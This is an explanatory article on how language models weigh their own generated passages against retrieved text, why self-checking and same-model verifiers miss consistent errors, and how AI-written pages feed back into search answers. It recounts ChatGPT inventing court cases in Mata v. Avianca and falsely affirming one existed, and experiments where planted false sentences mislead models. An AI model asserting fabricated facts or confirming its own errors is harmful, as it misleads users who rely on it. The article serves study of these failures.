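So GPT-4's preference for its own passage helped on average. It would have answered 763 of these questions correctly with the retrieved passage alone and 1,120 with its own passage alone. With both, it answered about 1,158 correctly, so adding a Wikipedia passage that contained the correct answer in 763 cases gained it only about 38 questions. The smaller Llama 2 did worse than it would have by always following its own passage or always following the retrieved one.

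GPT-4 could barely tell whether its own passage was right or wrong. It gave that passage's answer 91% of the time when the passage was right and up to 82% of the time when it was wrong. (The second figure is an upper limit because some replies will have matched neither passage.) By Bayes' rule, if GPT-4 sides with its own passage, the chance that the passage is right rises from 59.5% to about 62%, or slightly more. GPT-4 rarely followed the retrieved passage, but that choice was more informative. The retrieved passage was right in at least 58% of the conflicts where GPT-4 followed it, compared with 40.5% of all conflicts.

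These results cover only the questions where exactly one passage led to the right answer, which made up about 15% of the Natural Questions set for GPT-4. On the rest, the passages agreed, both failed, or the researchers couldn't trace the answers.

### Why the models followed the generated passage

A model may prefer its own passage simply because of confirmation bias, since the passage will tend to agree with what the model would have answered anyway. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking each question without any passage and keeping only the conflicts in which the direct answer, the answer from the generated passage and the answer from the retrieved passage all differed.

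For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, this left 457 cases in which only the retrieved passage was right. GPT-3.5 still gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time and the retrieved passage's answer 12.9% of the time. It went back to its direct answer in fewer than 1% of cases. Tan and colleagues summarise such results as

preference = (G − R) / (G + R)

where G and R are the shares of replies that match the generated and the retrieved passage. The value runs from −1 to 1, and here the ideal would be −1. It was 0.68 in these cases and 0.66 before the filtering, so removing agreement with the direct answer didn't weaken the preference.

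This is good evidence against the simplest form of confirmation bias, but it doesn't fully rule out the idea. Writing a passage can bring out an association that a direct question doesn't, and the same model may then accept that association when it reads the passage back. GPT-3.5 showed almost as strong a preference (0.63) for passages by the larger Llama 2, which suggests that shared weights aren't the whole explanation. But models usually preferred their own passages more strongly than other models' passages, so shared weights may still contribute.

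Poor retrieval doesn't explain the preference either. When Tan and colleagues replaced the retriever's choice with passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer, the smaller Llama 2 still followed a wrong generated passage nearly three times as often as the annotated one (a preference of 0.47).

The researchers attribute the preference for generated passages more to two properties of the text. One is similarity to the question. On TriviaQA, word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones, even though every generated passage in this set led to a wrong answer. When the researchers sorted the questions into five groups by this gap, the preference generally grew with it. The generated passage about Zeus is also more similar to its question than the retrieved one.

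The evidence on similarity is only correlational, and questions with a large gap may differ in other ways. Tan and colleagues tried to vary similarity directly but had trouble getting models to write a passage that answered the question without resembling it.

The researchers tested by experiment whether completeness affects the preference for generated passages. Retrieval systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length, so a retrieved passage may begin or end in the middle of a thought, while a model that writes to a word limit brings its passage to a close. The researchers had models write longer passages and then cut them to the length of the retrieved ones, keeping only questions on which the versions were about equally similar to the question. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, cutting lowered the preference from 0.75 to 0.48, or from about seven replies to one in favour of the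 generated passage to just under three to one. The result was similar whether the cut came at the end of a sentence or in the middle of one, so the preference seems to depend on whether the passage finishes its point.

A developer could therefore reduce the preference by splitting documents at natural breaks, but some of it would remain, since even the cut passages were preferred to the retrieved ones. Neither property indicates truth, because a false passage can resemble the question and finish its point as well as a true one. Tan and colleagues warn that generated pages on the web could mislead readers in the same way.

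### How readily newer models follow a false text

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer models on a simpler conflict, between the model's own answer and one false sentence in the prompt. The 450 questions came from PopQA, which is mostly about creative works. For example, Gus Trikonis directed the film *Supercock*, but the prompt for "Who directed *Supercock*?" began with "The director of Supercock is David Nutter."

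In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it answered the question first, then received the sentence in a later turn with a note that a new source disagreed. A third version, run on 100 of the questions, included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

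| Model | Sentence and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Some of this deference is reasonable. Without any text, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, and a model that can't name a film's director has little basis for rejecting a sentence that does. But lack of knowledge can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.5 deferred just as often when it had first answered correctly. In a further version, where a single message included a reminder of its earlier answer, it adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time when its earlier answer had been correct and 98.3% when it had been wrong.

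A model's knowledge of the subject made more difference when the model had already answered in a separate turn. GPT-5.5 then abandoned its answer on 94.6% of the questions about the least-visited Wikipedia subjects and 71.0% of those about the most-visited. The difference was the same size for Claude and almost zero for Gemini. Developers can't rely on models to resist false passages about obscure subjects, which is where models are most likely to write them.

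Jeripity Venkata's sentences were blunt assertions rather than fluent passages, and the experiment didn't vary how well the text was written. The paper compares two earlier experiments that suggest the quality of the writing matters. In one, researchers replaced the correct name in real passages with a wrong one, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In the other, a language model wrote a whole passage supporting the wrong answer, and models followed it about 96% of the time. The experiments used different models, which could also contribute to the gap. Still, a real passage with one name changed keeps many details that fit the original name, and those can reveal the change. A passage that a model writes around its own mistake doesn't contain those details. This may also explain part of the disagreement with Augenstein's finding that models often ignore context that conflicts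 with what they learned in training.

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 stuck to its own passage against Wikipedia, whereas Claude and GPT-5.5 usually dropped their own answer when a new source contradicted it. The tests also presented the evidence differently. In the newer tests, the contradicting source came last, the prompt stated that it disagreed, and the source gave its answer in almost the words of the question. Tan and colleagues' retrieved passages often required some interpretation. Both results would make sense if models tend to follow whichever text states an answer most directly, regardless of who wrote it. One could test this by giving a current model two conflicting passages, one generated and one retrieved, that are equally direct and complete.

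A model's design also affects how often it repeats a false text. Sadi and colleagues planted one false line among unrelated true ones and compared two families of small models trained on the same data. Pythia models are transformers, the usual design, and use attention to look back at any part of the text, while Mamba models carry forward a running summary of it. The test used facts that both 2.8-billion-parameter models had answered correctly without any text. In the longer texts, which had 31 lines, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 cases and Mamba in 210. Mamba could generally process the planted lines, since it picked up true ones about facts it couldn't answer without them, but that check covered only eight facts.

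Sadi and colleagues describe the transformers as deferring almost unconditionally to context. But their prompts included worked examples that asked the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the false line was also following instructions. Such an instruction can have a large effect. When Jeripity Venkata's prompt told the five newer models to rely only on the document, all of them gave the false answer essentially every time.

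GenRead's second prompt is close to that instruction, since it tells the reader model to refer to the passage. Replacing it with "use your own knowledge" would probably protect a current model against many false web pages. It would help much less against a false passage the model wrote itself, because the error came from that same knowledge.

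## Can a model check what it wrote against what it knows?

In 2023, a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had given him was real. ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist", but it had made the case up. Judge Kevin Castel described the exchange in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), his ruling in Mata v. Avianca.

Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the treaty on international air travel, and Schwartz wanted cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". ChatGPT's first answer cited no cases, but it invented some when he typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show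 me more cases".

One of them was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. Schwartz looked up the citation and couldn't find the case, but he relied on it in court anyway because he assumed ChatGPT had found it somewhere. Avianca's lawyers and the court couldn't find it either. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes the request for the Varghese opinion and a reply that begins "Certainly!" The opinion starts as a claim over one man's death, becomes a dispute over an airline's refusal to board another man, and quotes several other decisions that don't exist. Another invented decision, Petersen v. Iran Air, cites itself as precedent.

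Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real. His first affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before relying on the case in court and that ChatGPT had misled him. He later declared that he had asked only after a court order made him suspicious, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his firm, and the colleague who signed the filings.

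On either account, ChatGPT's answer was poor evidence. ChatGPT would probably have said "yes" whether or not the case existed, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1. The failed lookup was much better evidence, because the citation pointed to a published series of federal decisions, where a real case would have been easy to find. The contents of that series also didn't depend on anything ChatGPT had learned.

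Ludwig Wittgenstein described an older form of this problem in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, a person who isn't sure of a train's departure time checks it by recalling a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein argues that "justification consists in appealing to something independent", and that the remembered page can't confirm the time unless the person can test that memory too. He compares relying on it to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its report is true.

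Wittgenstein was arguing against justifying the use of a word by looking it up in an imaginary dictionary, but his argument applies just as well to a model that checks its own passage. Such checks can still help in two ways. Picturing a timetable page may help someone remember the right departure time, much as listing the first nine kings of Nepal helped a model name the tenth. A second copy of a newspaper would also reveal a smudge or misprint that affected only the first copy, though not a reporter's mistake, which every copy would contain.

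### What another check adds

Suppose a model's passages are right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If the checker accepts a passage, the chance that it is right is

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725 = 92%

If the checker shares many of the writer's errors and accepts 65% of the wrong passages, the same calculation gives 0.665 / 0.860, or 77%. The checker recognises right passages equally well in both cases, so the results differ only because it accepts a different share of the wrong ones.

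| Checks that accepted the passage | Chance that it is right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70% |
| One that accepts 65% of wrong passages | 77% |
| One that accepts 20% of wrong passages | 92% |
| The same 20% check, run again with the same result | 92% |
| Two independent checks that each accept 20% | 98% |

The last two rows differ because of which wrong passages the checker accepts. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong passages may have a one-in-five chance of missing any error each time it runs, so a second run would catch most of the errors the first run missed. Or it may always miss the same fifth of the errors, so a second run would catch nothing new. A developer who runs the check only once on each passage can't tell these two checkers apart.

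Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens between these extremes. Let p be the chance that a passage is right before any check, and let α be the chance that the checker accepts a particular wrong passage, which may be low for some errors and high for others. If the checker never rejects a right passage, then after k acceptances

P(right) = p / (p + (1 − p) · E[αᵏ])

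where E is the average over all wrong passages. If α is the same for every error, E[αᵏ] shrinks exponentially and a few checks are enough. If α varies, the wrong passages that survive the early checks tend to be the ones that the checker is worst at catching, so each further check removes a smaller share of them.

In Han's example, half the answers are right before checking, the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, five acceptances would make an answer 99.8% likely to be right. With the correlation, they make it 95.3% likely, so assuming independence makes the remaining error rate look about 20 times lower than it is. These figures come from a mathematical model, and real checkers may make errors in a different pattern.

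By the same formula, if the checker always accepts some share s of the wrong passages, the chance that an accepted passage is right can never exceed p / (p + (1 − p) · s), however many times the check runs. For example, if 70% of passages are right and the checker always accepts a third of the wrong ones, the limit is 87.5%.

### How many wrong answers do checkers accept?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, which is why self-checking seems promising. A solution to an equation can be checked by substituting it back in, and a finished Sudoku by applying the rules. But a statement such as "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia" has no equivalent test. A model with no documents needs the same knowledge to check the statement as it needed to write it.

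Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested self-checking on another task where it may offer little advantage. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The results imply they also accepted about 84% of their right answers. At those rates, acceptance would raise the confidence in the 70% example only to about 73%.

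Jin and colleagues tested whether checkers favor their own wrong answers or simply accept too many answers from any model. They had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each checker accepted answers in general and how hard each writer's errors were to spot, they found that the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

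One remedy is to hide the answer and have the model solve the problem again. On questions that a model had answered wrongly, the new answer repeated the old error, or was compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. Seeing the old answer was therefore not the only reason the models accepted these errors, since they would usually have made them anyway.

Many verdicts also depended little on the evidence. When the researchers replaced the image with the most similar one from the same dataset, 66.4% of the wrong acceptances and 70.4% of the right ones stayed the same. Some of these verdicts were reasonable, since a similar image may support the same answer. But if the checks were working well, changing the image should have affected right acceptances more than wrong ones, and it affected them slightly less, by four percentage points.

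Jin and colleagues found a way to make the same models better checkers. The model identifies a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, describes that detail with both answers hidden, and then chooses the answer that the description supports. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best existing method they tested. However, the results imply that the model accepted only about 62% of its right answers. In the 70% example, acceptance with this method would raise confidence to about 79%.

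When a model used the verdicts to revise its answers, the stricter check prevented some harm but produced no real improvement. Over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking and stayed at 41.3% with the stricter check.

Five of the models accepted a larger share of wrong answers on questions about medical images than on general ones, by 22 to 34 percentage points. These models could look at the image again, though, and the improved method depends on their doing so. A model that checks its own background passage has no image to return to, so these results can't show how well it would do.

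Stronger models make fewer errors, but their errors are also harder for a checker to spot. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini, a fairly cheap OpenAI model, check solutions to school mathematics problems by Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model.

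On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of one writer's wrong solutions, while two stronger checkers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, accepted only 5–9%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected at least 11% of the right ones. It could also solve most of these problems itself, but greater skill at mathematics wouldn't help it check a fact it had never learned.

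Rajput and colleagues also show that a developer who uses the same checker to measure a system's quality can greatly underestimate its error rate. In one series of tests, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3% according to GPT-4o mini's verdicts, but was between 14% and 32% according to the answer key. These results came from a single training run, so the exact rates may vary, but the gap is much too large to dismiss. This is circular verification of a whole system, because the measured error rate leaves out the errors that the checker misses.

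### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

Sometimes a model does have the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated this problem from missing knowledge by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained both the question and a wrong answer, such as "3" for 1 + 1. In the other, the wrong answer appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The blind spot is

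1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop from the first rate to the second. Across 14 open models that hadn't been trained to reason, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

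Tsui planted these errors, and the 64.5% figure is a ratio between two success rates. It is not the share of their own errors that models accept, although Han cites it that way. Planting the errors made sense for this purpose because a model could then know the right answer and still fail to correct the wrong one.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The likely explanation is the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in datasets that developers use to teach models how to respond. The typical example contained none in the ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

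The simple prompt is useful, but it can only bring out knowledge that the model has. Even when Tsui presented models with their own errors as somebody else's, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. These natural errors are closer to the ones in a generated passage. Some of the missed errors probably reflect missing knowledge, though the test can't establish how many. The main benchmark also contains only flawed answers, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct one.

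Models are better at correcting their reasoning when they are told that an answer is wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models write their reasoning in separate steps. When an answer was judged wrong, the model looked for its first faulty step, went back to the point before it, and tried again. This raised accuracy by 20–40% when an answer key was used to identify the wrong answers. The gain was smaller when the models judged their own answers.

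The difference between those two gains comes mostly from the answer key. With the key, the model learns that it has made an error, and the process stops as soon as an attempt is right, so a model with several attempts can benefit from luck. But the models also located their errors more accurately in separate steps than in ordinary reasoning, so they can do part of the correction themselves, although they lack a reliable sign that an answer needs correcting.

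### Asking a different model

A checker from another developer might have different weaknesses. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models that checked their own answers, answers from the same family of models, and answers from other families. Their measure is

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the 70% example, the gain is 22 points for the better checker and 7 for the one that shares the writer's errors. Across nine sets of questions, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. The gain also fell as the writer's and checker's answers became more similar. More accurate models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and gained no more from checking themselves than weaker models did.

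Lu and colleagues suspect that newer reasoning models already check their work while answering, which leaves less for a second check to find. Qwen 3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. This explanation is more favourable to the models than shared errors, but both may be true. Checking produced larger gains on mathematics and logic than on the other questions, which fits the idea that facts are harder to test without a source.

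Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the errors that different reviewers found. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. In new conversations, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found

56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%

Two reviews by Claude found 64 errors between them, or 42.7%. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 clearly helped, but GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer, since it found 64 errors by itself. The mixed pair also found more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 (82 versus 76 on the 29 pieces where all the reviews worked), but that difference could be due to chance. Song acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a better one.

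The two models' reviews were not independent either. If they had been, the expected total would have been

150 × (1 − 94/150 × 86/150) = 96 errors

which is 11 more than they found. Some errors are presumably hard for any reviewer. Song also notes several problems with the data. Claude's results varied from 29 to 56 errors between runs, and the software that scored the reviews could give credit for the right line number even if the reviewer had described a different problem. More importantly for generated passages, these were planted errors. A model that reviews them isn't checking its own false beliefs, so the experiment probably understates the advantage of a different model on that task.

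A different model can make its own errors as a checker. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms to those models' own training, and most of these involved rejecting a tool or feature as non-existent. A checker with an earlier training cutoff than the writer could reject a true passage in the same way.

Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Song, studied more than 350 models and found that different models often make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-choice question would have produced a match only a third of the time. The excess doesn't have to come from shared training data, because some wrong options are more tempting to people as well as models, but it weakens a check of one model against another whatever the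 cause. Larger and more accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing both models with better ones may not make their errors more independent.

The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, so a second model would accept a smaller share of the first one's errors. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it would confirm 30% of the first one's errors. In the running example, with 95% of right answers still accepted, its agreement would raise confidence from 70% to 88%. That is a worthwhile gain, but less than the 92% from a checker that accepts 20% of errors. Adding more models gives smaller returns. Han cites a finding that nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

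### Can agreement between samples reveal an error?

A model's own outputs do contain information about whether a claim is true. One way to use it is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations and see whether the answers agree, since guesses tend to differ. Semantic entropy, one of the methods that Song describes as relying on this idea, groups answers by meaning and computes

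H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If a chatbot gives three different titles for the same dissertation, H is log 3, or about 1.10. If it answers "Olympia" nine times and "Athens" once, H is about 0.33. If all the answers agree, H is zero.

This method might well have protected Schwartz. If he had asked for relevant cases in several new conversations, ChatGPT would probably have invented different cases each time. His question about Varghese was much less useful because it named the case, and a model can answer "yes" every time without having learned anything about the case. Such a check works better when the claim being checked isn't in the model's context.

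Even when most of a model's answers agree, they can still be wrong, and majority voting helped only slightly in the SSRL experiments. One reason may be that models repeat their errors. The models tested on medical images repeated about four-fifths of theirs, even when they couldn't see their earlier answers.

### Can a model's internal activity reveal an error?

Another way is to examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check single statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", without any documents. The checker is given only the statement, which may come from a person or from any model. This is harder than measuring how sure a model is of its own answer.

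Their method, INTRA, works like this:

1. The model reads the statement, and the software records the activations for each word or part of a word in the middle third of the network's layers.
2. In each layer, the software combines these activations into one list of numbers, with learned weights that give some words more influence than others.
3. A simple classifier turns each layer's list into a probability that the statement is true.
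4. A second formula puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale and combines them into a single score.

The researchers trained the classifiers on labelled statements made from Llama 3.1's answers to questions about people, places and works. The labels bring in outside information, so INTRA doesn't rely only on what the model learned by itself. But the finished system checks each new statement without outside evidence about it.

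The researchers tested 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small open models. The score below is the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a randomly chosen false statement as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would score 50.

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 61.4 |
| Probability that the model gives to the statement's wording | 68.8 |
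| Asking the model to rate the statement | 72.0 |
| INTRA | 73.3 |
| Asking the model to rate it with five Google snippets | 77.5 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, with no search | 84.0 |

The weights clearly contain information about truth. With Llama 3.1, INTRA matched the version that used Google snippets, at 77.7, in about a twentieth of the computing time. GPT-4.1 did better without search than the small models did with it, so a model that has learned more can recognise more false statements. The researchers didn't test GPT-4.1 with search, so it is unclear how much outside evidence would have helped the best checker.

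A checker that scores 77.7 is still far from reliable. If the scores for true and false statements follow bell curves with the same spread, setting its threshold to accept 95% of true statements means it will also accept about 71% of false ones. Acceptance would then raise confidence in the running example only from 70% to 76%. A stricter threshold would accept fewer false statements but also reject more true ones.

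INTRA had the best average, but with Phi-4 mini, the smallest of the three models, it scored 69.5, while two simpler classifiers scored about 73. Several methods did well on the kind of statement they were designed for and badly on others. In the five languages with enough data to compare, the best method for each scored between 59 and 71. Asking the model for a rating also worked poorly outside English, where the model refused or otherwise failed to rate up to 58% of statements.

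Wording probability worked better for well-known subjects than for obscure ones and failed on the rarest. INTRA was the best method at every level of popularity in the test on data like its training set. That is encouraging because models invent the most about obscure subjects. But a trained classifier can score well partly by learning which types of statement tend to be false, so a high average score doesn't show that it can detect whether a particular statement is true.

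### Why consistent errors escape

Detecting whether a model is unsure does not establish whether a claim is true. Sampling measures how much the model's answers vary, and the probabilities it assigns to wording measure how strongly it favours one text over others. Both depend on what the model has learned, so if it has learned something false, its answers can agree perfectly and it can assign them high probabilities.

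A model's wrong answers can be just as consistent as its correct ones. The training data may repeat a common misconception or confuse two people with the same name, or the fact may have changed since training, as with the most-followed person on Instagram. BERT's ratings of generated passages had a similar weakness, since they measured only whether a passage fitted the question.

Suppose a model writes 100 passages, of which 70 are right, 20 contain wrong guesses and 10 contain errors that the model would repeat every time. A perfect detector of guesses would remove the 20, raising the share of passages that are right from 70% to 87.5% (70 of 80). Running the detector again would leave the same 10 errors, so 87.5% is the ceiling in Han's formula.

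Real detectors will also remove some correct passages. A model may be uncertain about a fact because it appeared only once in the training data, and its first guess can still be correct. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to look for a source, but it doesn't show that the passage is false.

Activations could in principle reveal some consistent errors, because a network may hold traces of the right answer even when it usually produces a wrong one. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier research that found signs of such traces. Checking activations can't help when the right answer never entered the weights, such as when a fact changed after training. A classifier's average result over all false statements mixes guesses with consistent errors. A fair test would first collect errors that a model repeats in nearly every sample, then measure how many of them the classifier detects.

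## What happens when a model's output comes back as a source or as training data?

A model's consistent errors are hard to catch while it answers, and they can outlast the conversation. Someone may publish a wrong answer on a page that a search tool finds months later. A developer may train a model on it, or an assistant may store it in its notes. When the text later reaches a model, there is usually no sign that a model wrote it.

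### AI-written pages among cited sources

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that language models write about 50% of newly published online articles. Their share was 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and has been level since early 2025. The estimate is rough because many articles are now written partly by people and partly by AI, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

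Those pages matter here only if search tools cite them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which cited 26,266 different pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these pages, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). ChatGPT's figure is a share of all the pages it cited, including those whose text couldn't be extracted, so its share of readable pages was probably nearer 10%.

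The true shares may well be higher. Pangram correctly classified all 200 human-written texts in a trial, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share in the audit, the true figure would be about 23%, not 16%. A user who follows a citation may not realise that the page is AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages and found none that disclosed the use of AI. The audit didn't measure accuracy, and AI-written pages aren't necessarily false.

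Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found much higher shares for ChatGPT, 38.9% of its sources in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Most of their questions ask ChatGPT to compare products, places or people, such as the best restaurants in a city, and companies write many pages to rank well for such searches. The shares were 20.6% and 27.5% on their other questions. They also used a different detector and counted pages that it labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing.

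Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, may favour AI-generated pages. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that the summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages that the search had not returned, so search rank can't fully explain it.

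### When a model reads its own articles

None of these audits can establish whether the model that cites a page also wrote it. Druck and Smith simulated that case. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Their procedure goes like this:

1. Give a model a question along with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it, and collect ten answers.
2. Have the model expand one or more of the answers into an online article without changing the substance.
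3. Add the new article or articles to the model's sources and collect ten new answers.
4. Repeat for many rounds.

The experiment had three versions. Replace All ran for 10 rounds, with new articles replacing every source after each round. Replace One ran for 20 rounds, with a new article replacing one original source each round. Search ran for 30 rounds. The original pages stayed available, each round added one article to the pool, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant excerpts.

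For one question, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to name the best Twitch streamers. At first, some names appeared in all ten of its answers and others in only two. After five rounds of Replace One, every name appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc had gone from half of the answers to all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had often named at first, had disappeared. When the researchers ran the same question nine times, the final lists differed between runs.

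Druck and Smith call this collapse. A comparison question has collapsed when all ten answers name the same items. Other open questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, have collapsed when GPT-5.2 judges every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other. The table shows the share of collapsed questions in the first round, before the model had seen any article it had written, and in the last round.

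| Version, with GPT-5.2 Chat | Comparison questions, first round | Last round | Other questions, first round | Last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace All | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Across all 1,528 runs, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse, compared with about 8% that started that way. In a control without self-written articles, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling, so repetition alone doesn't cause the effect.

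Replace All and Replace One both assume that the search tool finds the model's articles, which makes collapse more likely. The overall figure doesn't depend much on them, though. Search accounts for 1,002 of the runs, and 75% of those collapsed, compared with 88% of the rest. The larger Search tests stopped early if the answers matched for four rounds in a row, which probably raises the rate a little because those runs had no chance to diverge again. New human-written pages, which the simulation doesn't add, might slow collapse on the real web.

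A single self-written article had a large effect. After one article replaced one source, 22.8% of the comparison questions in Replace One had collapsed, compared with only 28.7% when every source was replaced at once. For the other questions, the shares were 50.9% and 64.9%, though more of these had collapsed to begin with.

### Does the model favour its own work?

In that second round of Replace One, the model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time. It cited the AI-written pages among the original sources 9.4% of the time and the human-written pages 7.4% of the time, so a general preference for AI-written text can't explain most of the gap.

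Druck and Smith tested whether the model cited its own articles more often because they were better sources. GPT-5.2 scored each source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. It rated the self-written articles higher on most of them, especially for answering the question directly, and the same as the others on accuracy. Among the 193 sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the others 13.3%. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, being self-written added 26 percentage points to a source's citation rate, and being written by another AI added nothing.

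This is decent evidence that the measured qualities don't account for the gap, but it doesn't show that the model recognises or prefers its own work. Each article expands an answer that the model had just written from the other sources, so it effectively summarises them. A summary by a person or a different model might attract just as many citations. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of an article's content and style, and they leave testing another model's articles to future work. In the earlier tests with two conflicting passages, GPT-3.5 followed passages by Llama 2 almost as readily as its own, which gives some reason to doubt that authorship matters most.

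### Lost variety and lost accuracy

Druck and Smith left out factual questions because a question with one correct answer should get the same answer every time. Their 79.6% therefore measures a loss of variety, not the rate of false answers. A list of the best video games can be reasonable even if it never changes, but chance decides much of what remains on it. *Half-Life* appeared in every first-round answer to that question and in none by the tenth round. In general, items that every first-round answer had named dropped out about 7–10% of the time.

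Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which sells search-optimisation software, and some of their questions come from the company's tool for tracking prompts. Customers of such tools want to influence which brands appear in AI answers, so the finding that one page can shift those answers is good for Graphite's business. The researchers did publish their raw data, so others can check the counts.

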